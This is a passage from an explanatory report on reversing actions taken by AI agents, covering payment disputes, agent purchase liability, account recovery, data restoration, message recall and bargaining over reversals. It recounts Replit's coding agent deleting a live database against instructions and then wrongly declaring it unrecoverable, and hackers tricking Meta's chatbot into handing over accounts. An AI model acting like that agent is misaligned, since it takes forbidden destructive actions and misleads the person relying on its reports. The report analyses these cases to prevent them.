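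| FBI cases in 2025 | Cases | Reported loss | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 3,900 | $1.16 billion | $679 million | 58% |
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |

If the remaining 330 or so cases are international, the banks froze about 53 per cent of the money in those.

The FBI's 61 per cent "recovery rate" is the share of money that was frozen, and frozen money is still in the receiving bank. The freeze stops the account holder from spending it, but somebody must then decide whom it belongs to, and several victims may have paid into the same account. That is why the FBI also tells victims to contact their own bank as soon as they recognise the fraud and to request both a recall and a hold-harmless letter. The share that victims eventually got back could be well below 61 per cent.

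The percentages also measure dollars, not cases. If there are ten frauds, one of $1 million and nine of $70,000, and the banks freeze only the large sum, the share frozen is 61 per cent, but nine of the ten victims get nothing. The average domestic case in the FBI's figures involved about $233,000, so those figures are a weak guide to what happens to a transfer of 400 euros.

The team also sees only a small part of all fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 1,008,597 complaints that year and $20.877 billion in reported losses. The team's cases were about 0.4 per cent of those complaints, and the money it froze was about 3 per cent of those losses. But 3 per cent is too low an estimate for a victim who reports a bank transfer at once, because more than half of the losses involved cryptocurrency and many people presumably complained too late.

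In the United Kingdom, rules in force since October 2024 require payment firms to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending an instant transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. A victim can therefore be repaid in full even if the fraudster keeps all the money, so the reimbursement rate doesn't show how often a bank can pull a payment back. The scheme doesn't cover a mistyped account number or a dispute with a genuine shop.

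### Whether any payment is final

McKenzie argues that no payment is truly final, and that finality is better seen as a probability that depends on the payment system, the facts, the relationship between the parties and the law. This is nearly the opposite of Zhai, Li and Wang's classification, which lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible. McKenzie's most extreme example is a transfer of about $70 million in bitcoin in 2016. The bitcoin software has no way to reverse a payment, but the US government partly undid this one in 2022.

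Stablecoins are digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, stablecoin payments made through x402, a system for automatic payments on websites, are much closer to final because they settle instantly and no one has a right to a chargeback. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind transfers, but most require a request from a court or the police, so a consumer can't get a payment reversed just because they regret an order.

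The two accounts are compatible, because McKenzie discusses whether anyone can ever get the money back, and FBT Gibbons discusses what the payer is entitled to. The bitcoin case took several federal agencies more than five years. By McKenzie's figures, people make billions of payments a year and the state rules on a few hundred thousand, well under one in a thousand. McKenzie is right that an agent shouldn't set the chance of reversal to zero for any payment method, but a 400-euro payment that only a federal investigation could recover is final in practice for the person who made it.

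Staff can also be wrong about whether a payment is final. McKenzie reports that some American banks treat payments through Zelle, an instant payment network, as final because the network has no procedure for reversing them. But Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, applies regardless of the network's procedures. If a customer service agent tells a user that an unauthorised transfer cannot be reversed, an assistant should check the law before accepting this.

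| Payment method | Who can return the money | What the payer can rely on | Who bears the loss if a claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The merchant, or the banks through a chargeback | A dispute on listed grounds, usually within 120 days | The cardholder |
| Bank transfer | The payee or the receiving bank | A recall request, which they may refuse | The payer |
| Instant payment | The payee or the receiving bank | A similar request, but the payee can spend the money sooner; reimbursement for some fraud | The payer |
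| Cryptocurrency | The payee, or in rare cases a public authority or a stablecoin issuer | No standard right | The payer |

When an assistant chooses how to pay, it also affects how easily the purchase can be reversed. Paying an unfamiliar shop by card instead of by transfer may cost the user no more, and it adds a dispute procedure that the shop can't veto.

### When an AI agent makes the purchase

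The card networks wrote their dispute rules for human buyers and have only begun to adapt them to AI agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes the 24 October edition of the rules. Under rule 4.1.23.10, the cardholder is responsible for anything a registered provider of payment agents does, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

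This may turn out to be less harsh than it sounds. The rule includes no dispute procedure for agents, so a disputed purchase still goes through the ordinary conditions. If the desk arrives broken, a cardholder whose assistant bought it can presumably complain just as if they had bought it in person. The clause mainly weakens the claim "I didn't authorise this", because it treats the assistant's mistake as the user's own, and a user who orders the wrong desk by mistake generally has no ground for a chargeback.

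Visa's rules govern how banks and other financial institutions take part in its network, and don't bind cardholders directly. Visa refers cardholders with questions about a transaction to their issuer. The clause therefore affects a user through the issuer's decisions and the card agreement. Some banks are dealing with the matter themselves. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported on 24 November that Wells Fargo was telling customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money.

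American Express has announced something more generous. On American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, it promises that "in the future" it will protect eligible cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error. The conditions are strict:

- The card must be a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The agent must be registered with American Express.
- The agent must have sent American Express a statement of what the cardholder wanted, which the cardholder had authenticated.
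- The purchase must deviate from that statement.
- The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.

The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable costs. American Express may reject claims where the instruction was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. An error is easier to verify when, for example, a user asks for a desk no wider than 120 centimetres and the agent orders one of 140. The company can still change these terms, and it doesn't explain in its announcement whether it or the merchant would bear the loss.

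Nobody yet knows how often such claims succeed. Chargeflow notes that no public source reports even a dispute rate for agents' orders. Luke Gebb, head of innovation at American Express, told Fortune (2026) at the time of the company's April announcement that there had probably been "as many press releases" about agent purchases as transactions. An assistant can start from the rates for human buyers, but should treat them as uncertain.

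### Authorised access, unwanted purchase

Payment law mostly depends on whether the user authorised a payment. When an agent pays, that test doesn't separate whether the user let the agent pay for things from whether the user's instructions covered this particular purchase. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at twice the price. Under Regulation E, the payment probably counts as authorised because the consumer gave the agent access, so the consumer loses the rule's protection against unauthorised transfers.

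In the United States, whether a payment made by an agent binds the customer depends on the payment method, as Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains. For transfers from a consumer's bank account, the law presumes authorisation if the consumer handed over their credentials, even if the agent went beyond what they intended. A credit card payment is authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A wire or commercial payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment.

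The exception for credit cards gives users more options, but it is poorly suited to an agent's errors. If the user wanted a black desk and the assistant orders a white one, a shop that delivers the white desk has done what it agreed to do. The assistant made the mistake, but its provider takes no part in the dispute, and Chargeflow finds no card rule that makes the provider liable. That leaves the cardholder, who didn't want the desk, and the merchant, who had no way of knowing that.

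Users then have an incentive to misdescribe the problem. Goodwin warns merchants about buyers who dislike what the agent chose and claim a failure of delivery. The same purchase can reach the bank as fraud or as a consumer dispute, depending on what the cardholder claims, and the two have different rules on evidence and liability. An honest assistant should report that it made the purchase itself, by mistake, and estimate the chance of a refund on that basis. If it uses the success rate for fraud claims, its estimate depends on the user lying, much like that of the agent that treats a false damage report as a way to get a refund.

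Merchants may respond by refusing such orders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) says the merchant ultimately bears the loss unless it can prove that the cardholder properly authorised the payment. That is hard to prove when software places the order. According to FBT Gibbons, the usual identity check at an online checkout looks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm, and asks for a code or fingerprint if it finds none. An agent working alone can't supply either, so the payment fails.

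A better rule might place the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. For a misread instruction, that is usually the agent's provider. A New York enforcement attorney took this view at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The main difficulty is that providers would then face the false complaints merchants face now, from users who gave a clear instruction and later changed their minds. To identify these complaints, the rule would need a reliable record of what the user asked for.

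### What records of instructions would change

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the agent provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

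Luitel proposes connecting them. Before the agent starts, its provider turns the request into limits that a computer can check, and the user approves them. The provider signs a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task. A reference number for the task then appears in every company's records. At the checkout, the shop compares the order with the signed limits and blocks it if the limits forbid buying. This last step is the most valuable because it stops the purchase before there is anything to undo.

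Payment companies have built parts of this. According to Chargeflow's summary of Visa's rules, a registered agent may buy only within criteria set by the cardholder, the instructions must have an expiry date, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after processing. Some dispute periods start from the expected delivery date and may outlast the confirmation, so saving a copy helps when an order is slow. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's consent and the details of the purchase. According to another Chargeflow guide, Google's protocol and a Mastercard standard for storing consent as evidence went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, in May 2026 for joint development.

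Such records would help a bank distinguish three cases that now look alike, although they don't determine who pays. Either a stranger used the account, the agent exceeded its limits, or the user regrets a purchase that was within those limits. If the agent broke a clear limit, the user would have good evidence for a claim against the agent's provider, or under the protection that American Express plans. A user who merely changed their mind would find it harder to get the money back, since the merchant could show that the order matched the instruction.

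The problem would shrink further if users approved each purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for some American subscribers on 13 November 2026, and users confirm each purchase with a check such as a face scan. Chargeflow reports that the approval covers only the merchant, items, price and delivery details that the user saw, and that the user must approve again if a key detail changes. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November, would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract an agent makes, only those that meet limits such as a maximum price, or none.

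Records and approvals don't cover what the user never thought to mention. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows every instruction when booking a connecting flight but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags. The record would show a purchase within the agent's limits, but the user would have a ticket they could not use.

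## Getting back accounts, deleted data and sent messages

When someone loses access to an account, the provider first has to work out whether the person asking for it is the owner, whereas a bank that returns a payment usually knows whose it was. Suppose an assistant tidies the security settings of its user's email account. It deletes an old phone number, signs out every device and sets a new password, which it fails to save. The account still belongs to the user, but only the provider can let them back in.

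### How account recovery works

*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process found at Google, LinkedIn and Amazon.

1. The user clicks "forgot password" and enters the account's name. The browser also sends details such as its type and its IP address, a network address that roughly shows where the request comes from.
2. The provider compares these details with those of earlier logins and calculates a risk score.
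3. At low risk, the provider goes straight to its usual check, such as sending a code to the email address on file. At medium risk, it first adds a puzzle or a question about the account. At high risk, it may block the request.
4. Anyone who passes can set a new password, sometimes after a waiting period.

The researchers tried this on their own Google accounts in 2021 and 2022. In one test, the user could receive text messages on the registered phone but could not open the account's email. From a familiar browser, the user could register a new email address, and Google sent a reset link there after 48 hours. In the meantime, Google notified the owner, who could stop the request. The same user could not recover the account from an unfamiliar browser, even with the same phone.

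An assistant that runs on a company's server has a browser and IP address that are unfamiliar to the provider, so it looks much like a thief. It should leave the account recovery request to the user, who can make it from their home network on a laptop they have signed in from before.

The outcome can also change from one day to the next. Büttner and colleagues sometimes failed to recover an account that they had recovered earlier with the same browser, IP address and settings. A single attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence of whether recovery will work when the user needs it. After a failure, trying again from a better device is more promising than asking a seller again after a firm refusal. A provider's help pages may not be a reliable guide either, since an earlier study cited by Büttner and colleagues found that such pages usually differ from the actual procedure.

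Waiting periods protect owners by giving them time to object. According to Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed*, the delay lasts from a few hours to a number of days and may be longer for accounts with two-step verification, which requires a second proof besides the password. A new recovery phone number may take up to seven days to take effect, according to Google's *Set up recovery options*. Apple's process can be even slower. A reply to a parent's question on Apple's forum, *Forgot password cannot recover reset password waiting period* (Afghann, 2025), quotes Apple's guidance that recovery may take "several days or longer" and that support staff cannot shorten the wait. Recovering an account after five days does little to help someone who needs a boarding pass from its inbox tomorrow.

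Google also lets users name up to ten friends or relatives who can vouch for them. As Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* explains, the locked-out user gets a number and gives it to the contact, who must pick it out of three within 15 minutes. Recovery then depends on the contact being reachable and willing. Users cannot add a contact once they are locked out, and a new contact can help only after seven days.

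### Owners and thieves use the same procedure

A process that readily readmits owners also tends to readmit thieves, because the provider sees only a request and some evidence. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler et al., 2019) measured both effects at Google. It used 300,000 tests set during recovery requests from familiar devices or networks to represent owners, and about 51,000 tests set for people using passwords stolen through phishing (mostly fake login pages) to represent thieves.

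| Proof requested | Owners who passed | Owners who passed, of those who answered | Phishers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on a registered phone | 55% | 89% | 1% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 42% | 92% | 4% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 22% | 87% | 8% |
| State the phone number on file | 61% | 83% | 74% |
| Answer a security question | 22% | 38% | 7% |
| State when the account was created | 13% | 34% | 9% |

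The first column of percentages includes owners who skipped the test or gave up. A user who skips the text message and then taps "yes" on a phone counts once as a failure and once as a success, so no row shows the chance of recovering an account. Over 97 per cent of legitimate users who were given a test when signing in got into their account within a short time, but someone who has forgotten the password has fewer ways to get in.

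Phishers stated the phone number correctly more often than owners did. Even among those who gave an answer, phishers were right about 92 per cent of the time and owners 83 per cent, probably because victims had typed the number into the phishers' fake pages. If nine in ten requests come from owners, entering a code sent by text message raises the chance that the person is the owner from 90 to about 99 per cent, while stating the phone number correctly lowers it to 88 per cent. The comparison is rough because the phishers' attempts were not all recovery requests, but it shows how passing an easy test can make it less likely that the person is the owner.

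Google therefore sets the strongest test that the owner should be able to pass, and does not offer a weaker one to someone who fails it. This stops thieves from choosing the easiest test, but it also means that an owner who has lost their phone may stay locked out until they get back to a familiar device or network. Attackers targeting a particular victim still got past 24 per cent of the text-message tests and 10 per cent of the phone prompts.

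Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that, with help from AI, the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 per cent that year in the United States and Canada. The company did not give the rate itself, and a relative rise of 30 per cent could take it from 20 to 26 per cent or from 60 to 78. Meta had also added an optional selfie video to its recovery methods.

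Six months later, Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reported that hackers had for months tricked Meta's AI chatbot into giving them control of other people's accounts. The total was 20,225 accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* (2026). The recovery system did not properly check that the reset link was going to the email address registered to the account, so attackers gave their own address. The bug affected accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. A count of completed recoveries would have included all these thefts as successes.

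### Older success rates

Security questions used to be a common fallback for recovering accounts. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) studied them at Google and found that 40 per cent of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answers when they needed them, partly because many people had made up false answers that would be harder to guess. A 2016 summary of the paper gives success rates of 81 per cent for text messages, 75 per cent for email, and between 44 per cent (in French) and 61 per cent (in American English) for security questions.

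Asking more security questions did not make account recovery reliable. According to Google (2015), an attacker with ten guesses had a 1 per cent chance of answering two questions correctly, but owners remembered both answers only 59 per cent of the time. By then Google used questions only as a last resort and never as the sole proof of ownership.

The 81 per cent for text messages is nearly double the 42 per cent that Doerfler and colleagues reported four years later. The gap more likely comes from how each study counted people who never tried than from text messages becoming that much less reliable. In the later study, owners who entered a code succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

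The ranking of account recovery methods has held up better than the percentages. In *A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication Schemes*, Lassak, Markert and colleagues (2024) followed users for 18 months, because people often need a recovery method long after they set it up. Security questions and trusted friends led to fewer successful resets than email and text messages, so a recovery contact is better used as an extra, alongside an up-to-date phone number and backup address.

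### Appealing a suspension

A platform that has suspended an account usually knows who the owner is, so the dispute is about whether the owner broke the rules. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives users of all but the smallest platforms a way to challenge such decisions.

The platform must state its reasons. The user then has at least six months to file a free complaint with the platform, which may not decide it by automated means alone. If the complaint shows that the suspension was unfounded, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. A user who loses can go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision.

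The platform owes the user reinstatement if it made a mistake, but reinstatement is a favour if the assistant did break the rules, for example by posting the same advertisement 200 times. The assistant should therefore find out what it did before it estimates the user's chances. An honest complaint also has to admit that software placed the advertisements. The right to complain doesn't help a user whose only problem is that they cannot prove their identity, because the platform has not decided that they did anything wrong.

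Figures on reversed decisions can mislead because they depend on whether unappealed decisions are counted. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 owners appeal and 20 of them succeed. The platform has reversed 2 per cent of all its suspensions but 40 per cent of those appealed. For someone who intends to appeal, 40 per cent is the better starting estimate, adjusted for how their case compares with the 50. The 2 per cent is low mainly because few people appeal, so it doesn't show that the other 98 per cent of suspensions were correct.

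### Who can restore deleted data

Whether deleted data can be restored depends on who holds a copy and who has permission to put it back. A user can restore a file from the bin without help until the bin is emptied. Everyone who can edit a shared document may also have access to its older versions. Restoring data from a company's backup usually requires an administrator, who may have other priorities, and restoring it from a cloud provider's backup requires the provider's staff. The provider may keep that backup in case a data centre fails, and have no obligation to restore individual files for customers.

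A record of what happened is not enough to undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may contain the whole earlier state even though the agent has no authority to write it back.

Sometimes the only copy is on the user's own device, and small technical details determine whether it survives. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. Text in a plain box came back complete in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers, though they did not try forensic recovery. An agent that closes a tab to tidy the screen can therefore destroy an hour's writing, depending on the browser.

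Agents can also be wrong about what is recoverable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told the agent to make no changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

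Replit had kept the copies and built the restore function, and the customer could use it himself. The agent had misjudged recoverability twice. It treated the deletion as needing no special care, then declared the loss permanent without checking. If the customer had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could recover. An agent should look up which backups exist, test whether it can read them, and report what it has not checked.

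Restoring deleted data may not correct the notes that an agent keeps between tasks. If the agent has recorded that a customer table no longer exists, it may act on that note even after an administrator has restored the table. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that researchers concentrate more on how such agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how they recover from errors in it.

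### When other people have built on the result

Even someone with a complete copy and full permission still has to decide whether to restore it, because doing so can erase newer work. In the file tests described earlier, restoring a saved copy of a document erased what a second writer had added since. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git, the system programmers use to record changes to their files, and in SQLite, a small database program.

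| Agent's action | What a colleague did next | Simple undo | Undo with a check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's paragraph | Removed only the agent's edit, or stopped |
| Saved a set of changes in Git (a commit) | Saved another commit | Removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's | Stopped and kept both |
| Created a database table | Added a row to it | Deleted the row along with the table | Stopped and kept both |

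The Git result is the most alarming. The undo command goes back one commit, which works only if the latest commit is the agent's. If a colleague has committed since, the command removes the colleague's commit and leaves the mistake in place. The colleague's file stays on the disk, so the work is not lost, but it is no longer part of the shared history.

In the database test, dropping the table returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted. A check that compared only the two states would have recorded a perfect undo.

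Simple undo commands sometimes failed even when nobody else had done anything. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge, the documented undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. Dropping one kind of table left an empty internal table behind. That is harmless if the user only wants the table gone, but the result counts as compensation rather than exact restoration.

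Guarded methods check for later changes before they write anything. For a changed database row, Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value and wrote an instruction that restored it only if the row still contained the agent's value. The instruction repaired the row when a colleague had changed a different row. When a colleague had changed the same row, the instruction matched nothing and left the colleague's value alone. They tried each Git and database scenario on only two sets of text, so the tests show how an undo can destroy work but not how often it does.

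Stopping protects the later work, but the agent's mistake stays in place until somebody decides what to do. The person to ask is often the colleague, who became a counterpart only after the agent acted, by relying on the result. English law similarly protects someone who buys goods in good faith before a deceived seller cancels the original sale.

Using a result shouldn't by itself give someone a veto over undoing it. If an agent enters a wrong salary and a colleague copies it into a budget, the colleague has no claim to keep the wrong figure, but needs to know about the correction in time to redo the budget. A colleague who wrote three pages in a folder that the agent created by mistake has a stronger claim, because deleting the folder would destroy their work. Before undoing an older action, the agent should find out who has changed or copied the result, tell those whose work will become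 out of date, and ask those whose work would disappear. The number of people affected usually grows with time, so an action that the agent could at first undo alone may need three people's agreement by the end of the week.

### Messages

A message is easiest to take back before it leaves. Gmail's "undo send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds, and during that time the sender can cancel it without anyone else's agreement. A delay of ten minutes or an hour works the same way, but the recipient waits longer for the message.

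Once a message has been delivered, recalling it depends on the recipient's system. Microsoft Outlook can recall a message sent within one organisation, because the same mail system holds both mailboxes, but not one sent to a customer at another company. Many chat services let the sender delete a message for everyone, but a recipient may already have read it, copied it or seen it in a notification. A notice that the recall succeeded shows only that the message is gone from the mailbox.

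The sender can also ask the recipient to delete the message. The recipient is usually free to refuse, but some recipients have duties. For example, under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who receives a document that was obviously sent by mistake must promptly tell the sender, though the rule does not itself require the lawyer to return it. Even a recipient who agrees to delete everything cannot forget what they read, and the sender can rarely check whether they kept a copy.

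Waghmare and Sufi rate deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They make an exception for notifications that merely accompany another change. If an agent cancels a meeting and then restores it, the calendar is correct again, but ten people may have received the cancellation, and one of them may have booked another appointment for that hour. Deciding which effects to count takes some judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings of software tools with the help of an AI system, 67 came out higher than in their own draft and six lower, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change.

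Some disclosures are less final than others, because the information can lose its value. If an assistant emails a password to the wrong person, the user can change it, and the old password is then useless unless the recipient has already used it. A bank can likewise replace a leaked card number. Nobody can do the same for a medical diagnosis, or for an unkind remark about a colleague that the colleague has read. An apology may repair some of the harm, if the colleague accepts it.

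## Predicting whether the others will agree

A colleague can reject an apology for an unkind remark, and a shop can refuse to take back a desk after the return period ends. To estimate the chance that the other party will agree in cases like these, an agent can start by treating the reversal as a bargain, in which the agent asks the other party to give something up and may offer something in return.

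### What each side stands to gain

Suppose the reversal is worth v to the agent's side and costs the counterpart c. If v is larger than c, any payment to the counterpart between c and v leaves both sides better off. If c is larger, no payment does, and the counterpart will probably refuse.

Suppose the user can neither use the 400-euro desk nor sell it, so a full refund would be worth 400 euros to them (v = 400). The shop could resell the desk for 300 euros, so a full refund would cost it 100 (c = 100). Any return fee between 100 and 400 euros would benefit both. If they split the gain evenly, the fee is (400 + 100) / 2 = 250 euros. The shop refunds the remaining 150 euros, and each side ends up 150 euros better off than if the user had kept the desk.

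The split changes if the user has an alternative to returning the desk. If the user could sell it second-hand for 240 euros, a full refund would be worth only 160 euros more than the sale. An even split then gives a fee of 130 euros and a refund of 270. An assistant that finds a second-hand buyer before it contacts the shop can get a better refund, even if it never sells to that buyer.

The agent rarely knows c. Suppose v is 400 euros and the agent thinks c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 400. Offering a fee of 300 euros then has a 75 per cent chance of success and, if accepted, leaves the user 100 euros better off, for an expected gain of 75 euros. Offering 200 has only a 50 per cent chance but would leave the user 200 better off, for an expected gain of 100, the highest any single offer can achieve. The probability of consent therefore depends on the offer as well as on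 the shop, so an agent that reports a 50 per cent chance should also report what it plans to offer.

Offering money doesn't suit every case. A friend might take offence at being offered 50 euros to release someone from a promise but happily accept help on another Saturday.

### Hold-up

The user has more bargaining power before ordering, when ten shops are competing for the sale, than after delivery, when only the seller can take the desk back. If one buyer in five returns a desk and each return costs the shop 100 euros, a right of return costs the shop 20 euros per sale on average, and competition should keep its price close to that amount. If the user instead waits to negotiate a return until it is needed, and the shop then charges 250 euros, the same one-in-five chance makes the average cost to the user 50 euros.

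Economists call this hold-up. After one side has committed money or effort, the other can demand better terms because the first has nowhere else to go. The fee also rises with the user's need. If the desk is blocking a room that the user must clear by Friday to avoid losing another 300 euros, returning it is worth 700 euros to the user, and an even split sets the fee at 400, although the shop's costs haven't changed. An honest assistant doesn't have to mention the deadline, but it can't deny that the user has one.

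*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested language models in a game with a similar imbalance. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each chip left over earns 5. On some boards the red player can reach the goal alone, but the blue player needs at least one red chip. If one is enough, the red player loses 5 points by handing it over, and the blue player can gain 75. The models still performed poorly on these boards. They cooperated better when they could agree on a binding contract before moving. The six models, including GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, all date from 2025, so newer ones may bargain better.

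### Why counterparts agree for free or refuse at any price

Many counterparts agree to a reversal without asking for anything. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel freely, as long as they paid for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople who answered the same question said they often had to accept cancellations. The sellers accepted them because they wanted future orders, even though a court would have treated many of the cancellations as breaches of contract.

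The prospect of future business lowers the net cost of agreeing. If refusing a return would lose the shop later orders worth 130 euros in profit, accepting one that costs it 100 euros leaves it 30 euros better off than refusing, even without a fee. Concern for its reputation has the same effect when other customers are likely to hear about a refusal. An assistant that shops for thousands of people may offer much more future business than a person who buys one desk every ten years.

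A shop may also agree because it fears a card dispute, or out of sympathy. A hotel might release a guest from a booking because his father has just died, even if it never expects to see him again. The agent should count on sympathy only where the true reason for the request would earn it.

This tolerance depends on cancellations being occasional. In the slump after the First World War, so many buyers cancelled orders that American trade associations urged their members to sue every buyer who did.

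Other considerations raise the cost of agreeing, sometimes beyond anything the user could pay:

- **Precedent.** If the shop expects one late return to bring ten more requests like it, agreeing costs it 1,100 euros instead of 100. A request with an unusual reason is easier to grant because few other customers could use it.
- **Suspicion of fraud.** If the shop thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the box contains a broken desk worth nothing, its expected cost rises from 100 to 190 euros. Photographs help, and so does an offer to wait for the refund until the shop has inspected the desk.
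- **Lack of authority.** An employee who may not approve late returns has to refuse every offer. That refusal is weak evidence of what a manager would decide, so the agent should ask who can make an exception before it offers more money.

The counterpart must also do what it agreed to. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks, with nothing in the game forcing them to comply. When their partner cooperated, the models broke the agreement in 16–90 per cent of runs. Telling the models not to break the agreement, or giving them incentives to comply, reduced this to 2.8–13.1 per cent. An agent that negotiates with a shop's automated system should therefore estimate separately whether the system will agree to a refund and whether the refund will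 arrive.

### Why worthwhile reversals fail

A reversal that would benefit both sides can still fail because neither knows how much it matters to the other. The shop has a reason to exaggerate its costs, and the user has a reason to hide how badly they want to return the desk. If they mislead each other too much, they miss a deal both would have accepted.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully remove this problem. They considered a buyer and a seller of a single object, which here is the counterpart's consent. The theorem requires the following conditions:

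- Each side knows its own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their own expected gain.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure, whether haggling, sealed offers or mediation, makes the deal happen exactly when v exceeds c. Any procedure can be imitated by a mediator who asks both sides for their true values and then does what each would have done in the original bargain. If one side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original bargain. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which both sides answer honestly.

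Honest answers are expensive to obtain. Suppose that whenever v exceeds c, the mediator charges the agent c and pays the counterpart v. Neither side's answer affects the price it pays or receives, so neither gains by lying. But the counterpart receives more than the agent pays, so someone else must pay the difference.

To put numbers on this, let v and c each be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 400 euros. The reversal is worthwhile half the time. The mediator's average shortfall is 1/6, or about 67 euros per negotiation, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough. Without a subsidy, the procedure with the highest total expected gain completes the reversal only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, or 100 euros. On a square with v on one side and c on the other, these cases form a triangle with an area of

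1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32

Worthwhile reversals make up half of the square, but even with the best procedure, 7 in 16 of them fail. The reversals that fail are those that would bring the least benefit, so the two sides still obtain 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the total possible benefit.

In one simple procedure that does this well, both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the agent's offer is at least as high as the counterpart's demand, they settle halfway between. Let v be the most the agent would pay and c the least the counterpart would accept. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the agent offers two-thirds of v plus about 33 euros, and the counterpart demands two-thirds of c plus 100. If v is 400 and c is 100, the agent offers 300 euros, the counterpart demands about 167, and they settle at about 233. If v is 240 and c is 160,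 the agent offers about 193 and the counterpart demands about 207, so the deal fails even though both would have gained from any price between 160 and 240.

In this example, the chance of agreement is at most 9 in 16 even when the agent knows that a reversal is worthwhile. The figure changes with the ranges of values, so an agent can't apply it to every shop. But an agent should not assume that a counterpart will agree just because both sides would gain.

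The conditions also suggest when agreement is easier. If returning a desk always costs the shop less than 100 euros and is always worth more than 150 to the buyer, the ranges don't overlap, and a fixed fee of 120 works every time. If both values can lie anywhere from 0 to 400, only a quarter of returns go through at a fixed fee of 200, slightly fewer than the 9/32 above. Core2Learn's *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the theorem can also fail to hold when the two sides' values are related, or when they can bargain over how much to trade rather than trading all or nothing.

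An agent can also choose not to bargain hard. If it offers the full v, the counterpart has a reason to accept whenever the reversal is worthwhile, but the user gains nothing from the reversal. When the user cares mainly about getting the reversal, the agent can offer an amount between the most profitable offer and v.

### When several people must agree

Suppose the user has booked a holiday house for a group and can cancel only if all ten of the other guests agree. If each agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The rule for counting their votes can matter more than how willing each of them is:

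| Chance that each person agrees | All ten agree | At least nine agree | At least six agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 17% |

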